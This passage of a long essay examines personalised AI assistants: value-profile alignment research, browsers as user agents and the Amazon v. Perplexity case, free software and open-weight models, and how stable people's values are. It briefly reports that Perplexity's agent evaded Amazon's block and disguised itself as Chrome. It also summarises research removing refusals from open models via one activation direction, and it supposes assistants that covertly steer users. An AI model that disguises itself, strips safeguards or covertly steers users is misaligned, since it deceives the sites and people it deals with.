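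Models also make poor use of such facts. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured how much a model's predictions of people's opinions changed when the entire demographic identity in the prompt was replaced. In a Mistral model trained to follow instructions, the change was only 3.9% as large as the model's total error, so it made nearly the same mistakes about everyone. The model was old and small, and a better one might do more with the same information.

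### Adapting answers to a value profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, instead used what people reported about their own values. They relied on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which describes 19 values that people across cultures recognise but rank differently. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, so that neighbouring values are compatible and distant ones tend to conflict. They fall into four broad groups:

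- openness to change, such as independence and excitement;
- conservation, such as security and tradition;
- self-enhancement, such as achievement, power and wealth;
- self-transcendence, such as caring for others and protecting nature.

A representative sample of 959 Americans read 57 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them. The researchers measured each value against the respondent's own average, so a negative score means that the value matters less to that respondent than their values do on average, not that they reject it. They then chose 152 of the 959 profiles to be as different from each other as possible, with eight profiles for each possible top value.

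They also had language models write 1,501 dilemmas, each setting two values from different groups against each other. In one, someone wins a six-month residency to document street vendors' lives, but coordinates medicine deliveries for elderly neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins.

Real users face such conflicts too. Among 10,000 opening requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those (25%) contained a tension between values. Those 23 are about 0.2% of all the requests, though the count excludes conflicts that emerge later in a conversation.

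Nineteen values are too many to apply to one question, so the system selects two by giving each value a score:

score = importance to the user × relevance to the query

Importance comes from the questionnaire. A language model rates relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. With simplified value names and made-up numbers, Ana's question about resigning might give:

| Value | Importance to Ana | Relevance to her question | Score |
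|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Security | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

Benevolence and security have the highest scores, so they guide the answer. The answer would start with her father's care and protect her home and income. The prompt would also list achievement as a low priority, because her question involves it but she cares little about it. If its importance to her were even 0.3, achievement would replace security as one of the two guiding values.

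The relevance ratings are the same for every user, so the method still relies partly on a shared standard. Ana may see a question of duty where her brother sees one of money, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation can raise different values for different people.

The researchers compared eight ways of producing an answer, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Some used activation steering. Others used a small component for each value, trained on pairs of answers, one expressing the value and one not. Another model then rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. In the results below, "match" is the correlation between the ranking from these ratings and the user's own ranking, so higher is better. "Mismatch" compares how much emphasis each value gets, and lower is better.

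| Method | Match | Mismatch | Logic, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Trained components | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
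| Trained components and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

Demographic details made almost no difference, which is further evidence against guessing values from them. Naming the selected values worked better than supplying the whole profile. Much of that advantage seems to come from telling the model which values to play down. In a separate test, leaving out the user's low priorities cut the match from 0.363 to 0.295, close to the result for the full profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern, with a match of 0.064 without personalisation, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with the selected values.

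The model's logic scores fell as the match improved, but human readers gave higher scores than the model did. They rated the best-matching method 3.88 out of 5, compared with the model's 3.41.

Human readers also noticed less of a change in values than the correlations might suggest. When 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, the selected values averaged 4.62 out of 6 with the personalised prompt and 4.44 without it. They did not rate answers from the methods with the highest match, and nobody in the study got advice about a dilemma of their own. The results show that a model can reason from values it has been given, but not that people make better decisions or are happier with them when it does. The method also assumes that a person's value profile lasts.

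It worked least well for self-enhancement values. The best method reached a match of 0.57 for users who ranked caring highest and 0.41 for users who ranked power over others highest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models are cautious and prosocial by default, so advice favouring status or wealth goes against their training. The judge also gave lower logic scores to answers based on more self-focused values, perhaps because it was biased against the values themselves.

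But these users are also badly served by an assistant that doesn't adapt. Without personalisation, the match was −0.04 for users who put power first and 0.20 for those who put caring first, so the power-first users gained more from the best method. In the residency dilemma, the ordinary model advised a user who prized achievement and independence to stay at home, while every version that used this person's values recommended going. By Alan Patten's standard of equal accommodation, ambitious users would still have a complaint about the personalised assistant, but a smaller one than about the ordinary model.

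## Are web browsers and free software good precedents for AI assistants that answer to their users?

Engineers have argued for decades about whom software should serve when it acts on people's behalf. Two positions from that argument now come up in debates about AI assistants. Many of the engineers who write web standards hold that a browser should put its user's interests ahead of those of websites and its own maker. Free software campaigners hold that users should be able to inspect and change any program they run, so that they don't have to depend on its maker's loyalty.

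### The browser as user agent

When Ana opens her bank's website, the bank's server sends text, images and small programs to her browser. The browser displays the page and runs the programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can't read her files or alter her computer. Web standards call the browser a user agent, software that acts on behalf of its user. Without one, Ana would have to install a program from every company she dealt with and trust each company with everything on her computer.

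*The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020) presents this arrangement as an example of design that works for users. The document, also known as RFC 8890, gives the view of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that guides the writing of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard and is not binding. The Board advises that when the needs of end users conflict with those of network operators, publishers, governments or anyone else, standards writers should favour the end users.

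Nottingham writes that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users and should go out and ask the people their decisions affect. He also concedes that a few browsers can represent the interests of very different individuals only imperfectly. But because public standards define the browser's role, several companies can make one, and an unhappy user can switch fairly easily. This gives each company a reason to consider what users need.

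Robin Berjon's 2021 paper, *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents*, takes the word "agent" more literally. A fiduciary duty legally requires someone entrusted with a task to put the other person's interests before their own, as a solicitor must when handling a client's money. A browser could plausibly have such a duty because it handles almost everything its user does online, and few users can check what else it does with that information. The writer Cory Doctorow, discussing the paper on his site Pluralistic, calls the term "user agent" a holdover from a time when technologists were trying to build a digital world that served its users.

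The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards, has since extended the idea to AI. Its Technical Architecture Group issued a draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), on 24 August 2026 and the final version, W3C's *User Agents* (2026), on 22 October. The final version is a "group note", a kind of document that neither W3C nor its member organisations endorse. *User Agents* defines a user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, and expressly includes generative AI systems that summarise websites, help people navigate them or carry out tasks on them.

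The note sets out three duties. Software can't owe anybody anything, so in practice they fall on the company that makes it. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to look for a care home online:

| Duty | In a browser | In Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Websites can't open a user's files unless the user selects them | It doesn't reveal her savings to the care homes it contacts |
| Honesty | The address bar shows when a connection is not secure | It tells her which sites it relied on and which forms it filled in |
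| Loyalty | The user's interests come before the maker's and everybody else's | It doesn't favour homes that pay its developer |

The final version sets a higher standard for honesty than the draft did. When software transforms content or acts in ways the user can't readily observe, it should show the sources it used, the actions it took and the results. This suits AI agents much better than a padlock icon does. The final version is looser about money. The draft allowed makers to collect payment only if it was fair and agreed in advance, while the final version requires only that payment doesn't change whom the software must serve.

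Even a browser's loyalty to its users is hard to judge. Around 2012, browser makers feared that film companies would keep their films off the web unless browsers could prevent copying. They eventually agreed to build in a copy-prevention system called Encrypted Media Extensions. W3C's engineers describe the deal as an imperfect bargain on behalf of users, who might otherwise not have got the films at all, and acknowledge that many people think it was a mistake. The engineers consider a browser maker loyal if it puts its users first, even if it bargains badly. But users can't observe a company's motives, and browser makers also had commercial reasons to want films on the web.

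### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent is of little use to Ana if websites can block it. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested whether American anti-hacking law lets websites block agents.

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explained how Comet works in a brief to the appeals court, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Comet has three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. If Ana asks the assistant to find a shower seat for her father on Amazon, it sends images of the page to Perplexity. The AI systems work out what to click, and her browser carries out the instructions. Amazon's servers exchange data only with her browser.

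Amazon wanted AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of its shop if told to. According to its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within a day Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. On 4 November it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

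On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. Her ruling relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. The injunction would have barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it before it took effect.

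Perplexity argued that its agent does only what a person with a browser does. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), it also accused Amazon of protecting its own AI tools from competition and wanting to "bombard" shoppers with adverts. Amazon objected that Comet hid that an agent was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. This objection is not purely commercial, because a shop has reason to want to know whether it is dealing with a customer or with software that might repeat a wrong order many times.

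Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity, mainly because of how the injunction would affect other people. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that the injunction would endanger journalists and researchers, who often need automated tools to investigate large platforms and, on Amazon's reading of the law, could be prosecuted for using them. EFF, joined by the browser maker Mozilla and others, warned that websites could forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. It noted that Facebook had threatened legal action in 2020 against the developers of a small browser that let people customise how Facebook looked.

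At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as a user handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report on Stockopedia.

The court chose a different analogy when it set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity isn't accessing them either, because its servers never contact Amazon's, which leaves the user as the one who does. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the judges distinguished the Facebook case, in which the outside company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges also worried that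 Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The judges kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided only what counts as access under the two anti-hacking laws, and only for Comet as described in the evidence. An agent that contacts websites from its developer's own servers might get a different result. Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, asks where this leaves users, since a ruling that they are the ones accessing the site may expose them to lawsuits.

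Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive" agents and should set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The dispute then moved to contract law. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents breach the conditions its customers have agreed to. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Constantin (2026) describes these events in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said must respect a restaurant's decision not to take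 part. It also complained that agents bypass its shop's personalisation and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Amazon does have Ana's purchase history, but it also has a financial interest in what she buys.

The August ruling supports the idea of a loyal user agent less than advocates might hope. It decides who counts as visiting a website under one law, but doesn't address whose interests the assistant has to serve during the visit. An assistant that steered Ana towards the most profitable shower seat would also have passed the court's test, as long as it worked through her browser. A separate class action, reported on 30 November by Chen (2026) in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, deals with Perplexity's conduct towards its own users, and concerns whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works.

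The case also shows that W3C's duties require an agent to be honest with its user but don't cover what it should tell a website. An agent that identifies itself is easier for the site to block, so disguise can serve the user at the site's expense. The user's interest alone can't settle that conflict, just as Ana's values don't settle what should happen in her father's affairs.

### Free software and the right to change a program

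A browser's users still depend on its maker to keep it working in their interest. The American programmer Richard Stallman wanted to end this kind of dependence. Around 1980, his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a new Xerox printer that often jammed. He had altered an earlier printer's software to alert people to jams, but he could not do the same for this one because he lacked the source code, the version of a program that programmers write and can read. A researcher elsewhere had a copy but refused to share it because of a confidentiality agreement. Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985.

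The Foundation calls a program free if its users have four freedoms, which it numbers from zero:

- 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose;
- 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code;
- 2: to give copies to others;
- 3: to give others copies of their changed versions.

The "free" in free software refers to liberty, not price. Few people can program, but those who can't can also benefit, by using someone else's changed version or paying for a change they want.

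Having the source code doesn't help if the device rejects changes. TiVo's digital video recorders ran free software, but the hardware would start only versions the company had approved. In 2007 the Foundation revised its main software licence to prevent this. Anyone who sells a consumer device containing software under the new licence generally has to give buyers what they need to install their own version. EFF made the same argument about ownership in a post welcoming RFC 8890, saying that owners should decide who repairs their devices and which ink goes in their printers.

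In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* (2010), Stallman argued that doing your computing on somebody else's server is even worse than using an ordinary closed program. People who buy a closed program at least have a copy of it, but people who use a server don't. They also have to send the operator their data, and the operator can change the program at any time. Publishing the source code wouldn't solve this, because users still couldn't change the copy on the server. His objection is to using a server for tasks that are entirely the user's own, such as translating a text, which she could do on her own computer with the right program. He doesn't object to buying from an online shop, because that involves the shop's computing as well as the customer's.

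Most uses of an AI assistant resemble the translation in that nobody else needs to take part, as when Ana asks whether she can afford to resign. By Stallman's standard she should be able to run the model herself, but mainstream assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't allow that. His test differs greatly from the Ninth Circuit's, as Comet shows. The judges treated the user as the person visiting Amazon because the browser runs on her computer, but the systems that decide what to click run on Perplexity's computers, where she can't inspect or change them.

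*AI Agents are not ready* reaches a similar conclusion from the law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its weights, its developer's hidden instructions and its safety filters, none of which the user can observe or modify. The paper concludes that such an agent can't give undivided loyalty. That seems too strong as an objection to all servers, since clients can't observe their solicitor's thoughts either. But a solicitor can lose her licence for favouring someone else, while a user who suspects an assistant of doing so has little evidence to use.

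### What the four freedoms require of a model

A language model has no exact equivalent of source code. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Nobody can read these as a programmer reads code, but they are easier to adapt than an ordinary compiled program, because anyone who has them can train the model further. Applied to a model, the freedoms would require roughly this:

| Freedom | What the user needs |
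|---|---|
| 0: run it for any purpose | The weights, a licence that doesn't restrict uses, and a powerful enough computer |
| 1: study and change it | The weights and the training code, and more computing power; whether the training data are also needed is in dispute |
| 2: share copies | A licence that allows copying |
| 3: share changed versions | A licence that allows changed copies |

The two main organisations in this area disagree about training data. In October 2024 the Free Software Foundation said it couldn't call a machine learning application free unless its training data, and the scripts for processing them, also respected users' freedoms. It accepted that developers may have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records. In that case, it said, the application would not be free, but using it for work vital to society might be excusable.

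The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in the same month. The definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a detailed description of the training data. Together, these should let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. But developers may withhold data they can't lawfully share. Critics replied that nobody can fully study a system without its training data. Supporters feared that a stricter rule would exclude almost every useful model, including any trained on private health data.

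Most models that people call open source fail both tests. Developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta let people download the weights but don't release the training data or describe it in the detail the definition requires, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term. Meta's Llama licences have also restricted what people may use the models for, which conflicts with freedom 0. A few developers also release the training data and code, including the Allen Institute for AI for its OLMo models and the non-profit EleutherAI, which joined EFF's brief, for its Pythia models.

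For personal alignment, the weights matter more than the training data, because outsiders need the weights to freely add small trained components like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's or to use activation steering. But if Ana suspected that a model favors careers over family because of its training data, she, or a researcher acting for people like her, would need that data to find out.

Computing power can limit users even when the licence doesn't. The memory a model needs is roughly:

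memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. The version of Llama that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used has 8 billion. At two bytes each, they need 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Storing them less precisely, at half a byte each, reduces this to 4 gigabytes with some loss of quality. DeepSeek's V3 model, from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. If Ana rented a computer that large, she would again depend on somebody else's hardware, but she could still choose the model and its instructions.

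Someone with one good graphics card can adapt an 8-billion-parameter model by training a small added component, but individuals can't afford to train a large model from scratch. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. So users can realistically adjust a developer's model but can't choose its original training data. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones and too large to run on a home computer, so a user who wants full control usually has to accept a weaker assistant.

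That tradeoff may be worthwhile for some purposes. A model on Ana's own computer has no hidden instructions from a company unless the program that runs it adds them. It doesn't change overnight, and it can use her father's medical history without sending it anywhere. This would answer much of the privacy objection to assistants that remember people's health. However, the downloaded model still has the defaults its developer trained into it. Anyone may change them, but a user who doesn't gets the same shared standard as everybody else.

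Freedom 0 also puts other people at risk. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) largely stopped 13 open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests by erasing a single pattern from each model's activations. Companies that release weights therefore can't enforce their own limits, the middle layer in Kirk and colleagues' scheme. The law still applies to the user, but nobody can stop a harmful request before the model answers it. Since users of free software may run it for any purpose, the movement has no principled way to release a model to Ana and withhold it from a fraudster. Defenders of personal alignment don't have to endorse Freedom 0, because a company can let users set their own values while keeping control of its limits on harm to others.

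### How an assistant differs from a browser

A browser mostly shows people what others have published. If it displays a user's bank balance wrongly, the mistake can be confirmed from the bank's records. An assistant's advice about whether to quit a job has no original to compare it with. The assistant has to decide which considerations to mention and how much weight to give each, so a developer can be honest about its sources and still favour one way of life. Browser makers seldom face this problem, and their standards offer little guidance on it.

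W3C's definition also covers only part of what an assistant does. An assistant is a user agent when it searches care home websites for Ana, but not when it answers her question about duty from its training, without visiting any website. The note lets the parts of an application that show only its own content act for the company, as long as users can tell which parts these are. If the difference isn't clear enough, the company is expected to follow the duties throughout. Chat assistants often mix facts from websites with their own advice in one paragraph, so it would be reasonable to apply the duties to the whole answer, though the note's example is a browser without an address bar.

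Even then, the duty of loyalty is to the user's interests, which may differ from her values. The difference hardly matters for most of what a browser does. Nearly everyone has an interest in keeping passwords secret, for example, whatever their values. But it matters for Ana's decision about whether to resign. A developer could sincerely believe that resigning is against her interests and have its assistant argue for keeping the job. The developer would then be putting her interests before its own, but still overriding her judgement about what matters. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes making loyalty in this sense a legal duty because it protects users from advertisers and from the developer's commercial interests, but it doesn't protect them from paternalism.

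W3C's duties do leave some room for individual preferences. The data that websites learn about someone should match that person's preferences, and users can choose to share more. Browsers handle danger similarly. Their default settings are protective, such as blocking a page that looks like a scam, but they usually let a determined user go ahead anyway. They don't always allow this. For example, if a bank has told browsers to accept only secure connections to its site, they won't let anyone click past a faulty security certificate.

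This is a good model for an assistant's warnings about resigning. The history of browsers also shows that people can override warnings out of habit. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software or fake websites. The two browsers had different users and showed warnings in different circumstances, so design may explain only part of the gap. Still, a company can't assume that everyone who overrides a default has thought about it, or that nobody pays attention to warnings.

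Hundreds of millions of people use the same browser with nearly the same defaults, and those who want something different change a setting or install an extension. Browsers don't usually infer that a user is devout or impatient and change the page to suit them. They are therefore a clearer precedent for an assistant with shared defaults that users can override than for one that adapts to each user by itself.

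Free software gives no stronger support for automatic adaptation. Stallman wanted the printer's source code so that he could add the alert himself, and he didn't claim that Xerox had a duty to add it for him. Similarly, a right to modify an assistant would stop its developer from preventing changes, but it wouldn't require the developer to find out what Ana values and build an assistant around it. To justify that duty, a defender of personal alignment has to return to the arguments from reliance and fair dealing.

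The difference matters less for assistants than for printers, because Ana can change how an assistant behaves without knowing how to program. If she writes "assume that I will look after my father, and help me afford it", she has done in one sentence what Stallman needed source code to do. A developer that has its assistant follow such instructions gives her much of the practical benefit of freedom 1. A developer whose assistant accepts the instruction but still recommends that she keep her job is closer to TiVo, because she can write the change but can't make it take effect.

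She also needs to be able to switch to another assistant. Nottingham's case for browsers depends on users being able to switch, and under W3C's duty of loyalty a browser maker must not hinder them by locking up their bookmarks, history or passwords. The equivalent for an assistant is what it has learned about the user. After two years of conversations, switching could mean explaining her mortgage, her brother and her father all over again. If the assistant's memory is written in ordinary words and the company lets her export it, she can take it with her. But a numerical code like those Kirk and colleagues trained for PRISM-X works only with the model it was trained for.

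## Are a person's values stable enough to be a target?

A record of a user's values is useful only while it remains true. Suppose an assistant noted in March that Ana puts her father's comfort before her income. By June she might rank them the other way round. If users' values keep changing like this, a developer might reasonably stop trying to follow them and apply one carefully chosen standard to everyone.

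Ana's answers could change for several reasons, and each calls for a different response from the assistant. The assistant may have worded its question differently, or she may have been exhausted in March and rested in June. Her values may also have changed more deeply, as people's sometimes do when they become parents or move to another country.

### Answers that depend on the question

The best-known evidence on wording comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

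- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. About an hour after choosing between the bets, the students imagined owning a ticket for each and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot, although anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it.

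Carelessness would produce mistakes in both directions, but 83% of the students never made the reverse switch. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the risk. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

The pattern also held for people gambling their own money. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), 44 people played a similar game in a Las Vegas casino. Among the favourable bets, players chose the safer one 229 times and then priced the other higher in 185 of those cases (81%). People may not see these reversals as a problem. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen one bet three times and priced the other higher three times, and he said he was satisfied with his answers.

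Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than recalling one they already have. If the assistant asks Ana whether she would rather resign or take unpaid leave, she may think mainly of her father. If it asks how much salary she would give up to look after him, she may think mainly of money. If the assistant stored either answer as her values, it could be storing a preference that its own question helped create.

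The bets in these experiments were almost equally good, though, which makes a preference between them easy to change. They were also specific options, whereas values are broader. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and vary in importance. He warns against inferring them from questions about particular situations. In one well-known survey, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. Assistants that infer values from chats have the same problem, because nearly everything a user types concerns a particular situation.

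Stable values also don't guarantee a stable decision. Ana could value both duty and security all her life and still not know how much of her pension she would give up for a year of her father's comfort. The assistant can ask her about that trade-off in two ways and, if her answers conflict, point this out before recommending anything.

### Moods and second thoughts

Researchers know less about how users' judgements shift over days or weeks. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that developers usually collect ratings right after people read an answer, and argues that these ratings can mislead when the consequences come later. For example, a user may rate a blunt answer highly on Sunday and regret acting on it by Thursday.

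*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the values people care less about may vary with how they feel at the time, though the study measured people two years apart and so could not observe moods directly. Until this is tested directly, an assistant can avoid treating one evening's messages as a lasting commitment. It can easily ask the user again before sending a resignation letter, though it doesn't need to before suggesting a recipe.

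### How much values change over the years

Researchers measure lasting change by giving the same people a values questionnaire more than once and correlating the results. A high correlation for a single value, such as security, means that the people who cared about it more than other people did the first time mostly still did the second time.

*Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* reports one-year correlations for the four broad groups of values. Lake and colleagues measured 20 narrower values. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed people for 12 years and grouped items from an older questionnaire into nine of Schwartz's values.

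| Study | People | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* | A large German panel | 1 year | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australians | 2 years | 0.55 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

In the Dutch surveys, the correlation was already down to 0.53 after one year and fell only to 0.44 after 12. Most of the shortfall therefore appeared in the first year, which suggests that it came more from short questionnaires and passing moods than from a slow change of outlook. If all of the first-year shortfall were measurement error, the underlying correlation over 12 years would be about 0.83 (0.44 ÷ 0.53). That estimate is probably too high, because some people do change within a year. The sample may also have made values look more stable than they are, since it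 included only people who had answered all seven surveys, and they were older and slightly better educated than the original panel.

Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's own ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, with 0.48 for the youngest group, who were about 21 at the start, and 0.64 for those who were about 54. For a quarter of all participants it was below 0.47, so a company that kept a profile for 12 years would badly misdescribe many of its users. Part of the 0.61 reflects preferences that most people share, such as ranking kindness above power, so even two strangers' rankings would tend to agree. The 0.44 figure is better evidence that differences between people last, because it compares people with one another on one value at a time.

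The values that people care about most are generally the most stable. In the Australian study, the average correlation rose to 0.77 around the 80th percentile of importance. For wealth, it was 0.92 around the 80th percentile but only 0.25 around the 20th. An assistant can therefore rely more on a record of a user's few strongest commitments than on a complete ranking of their values.

Caring for people close to you was an exception, with a correlation of about 0.5 however much people valued it. If Ana looks after her father out of affection, her motive is one that was no more stable among people who valued it highly. If she does so because she believes children should honour their parents, her motive falls under conformity in Schwartz's list, and both conformity values in the Australian study had correlations of about 0.8 among people who held them strongly. An assistant that knows only that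 she wants to care for him can't tell which motive she has.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, conclude from two German panels that values keep developing in adulthood. One panel followed peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of about 28. Their average rating for conservation values, such as social order and respect for tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from −1 to 7. The other panel covered the general population for 26 years, though its questionnaire was not designed to measure Schwartz's values. About half of the variation in answers came from individuals changing their answers over time, but steady individual trends explained only 5% to 10%, so few people moved far in one direction. Most of the average change came between the mid-20s and mid-30s.

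### Choices that change the chooser

Averages can hide the cases that matter most, because some decisions change the person who makes them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they care about. Her standard example is becoming a parent. Caring full-time for a dying father could be another. Ana can't fully know beforehand what it will be like, and after two years of it she may rank her career and her family differently than she does now.

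Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally by imagining how each outcome would feel and picking the best. They can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Critics reply that Ana could rely on reports from people who have been carers. An assistant can collect those reports, but they describe how carers usually feel, and Ana may feel differently. It could also suggest a month of leave as a trial, so that she gets some of the experience before giving up her job.

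Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to change their own values. Someone who takes a music class to learn to love classical music has incomplete reasons for going, because they can see only part of what makes the music worth the effort and hope to see the rest later. Lang (2025) explains in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that Callard thinks aspiring people need teachers and encouragement, but that nobody can do the work for them.

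Suppose Ana finds afternoons with her father tedious but wants to become someone who enjoys his company. An assistant that served only her present tastes would hire someone else to sit with him. An assistant that treated her as if she had already changed would schedule every afternoon with him, and she might give up within a week. A better assistant would plan two afternoons and ask her how they went. More information could not replace this trial, because Ana already knows the facts about her father and still has to learn to enjoy being with him.

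Callard's cases weaken the idea that a person's values are an unsuitable target for an assistant if they are changing. Ana is changing her values on purpose, so an assistant that ignored them because they were changing would be ignoring the project she cares about.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew offers a way to decide when values change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a rational choice should take account of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, each with its own weight:

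overall worth of an option = sum, over all selves, of (weight of the self × worth of the option to that self)

Of Ana's two options from earlier, resigning scores 9 for her father's comfort and 2 for her financial security, while unpaid leave scores 6 for his comfort and 7 for her security. At 30 she cared mostly about security, and she expects to care about both equally at 60.

| Self | Weight on comfort | Weight on security | Worth of resigning | Worth of unpaid leave |
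|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 30 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Ana now, at 45 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Ana at 60, as she expects to be | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

If she gives these selves weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, resigning is worth (0.1 × 4.1) + (0.6 × 7.6) + (0.3 × 5.5) = 6.62, more than the 6.34 for taking leave. But she may think that her older self should count for more, because that self will live on the smaller pension. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, resigning falls to 6.20 and taking leave rises to 6.40.

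The result depends on numbers that nobody can measure. Ana has to guess what she will care about at 60, and the sum works only if a score of 7 means the same to her at every age. She also has to decide how much weight to give each self. People feel bound by old promises and by projects they gave years to, which is a reason to count her 30-year-old self even though nothing can benefit that self now.

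An assistant could estimate Ana's future values from studies such as the German panels, but an average trend is a poor guide to one person. If it gave her 60-year-old self half the weight without telling her, it would be steering her, even if its motive was prudent. It can instead warn her that the answer changes when her older self counts for more, and let her decide whether to use that warning.

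### Does instability favour a shared standard?

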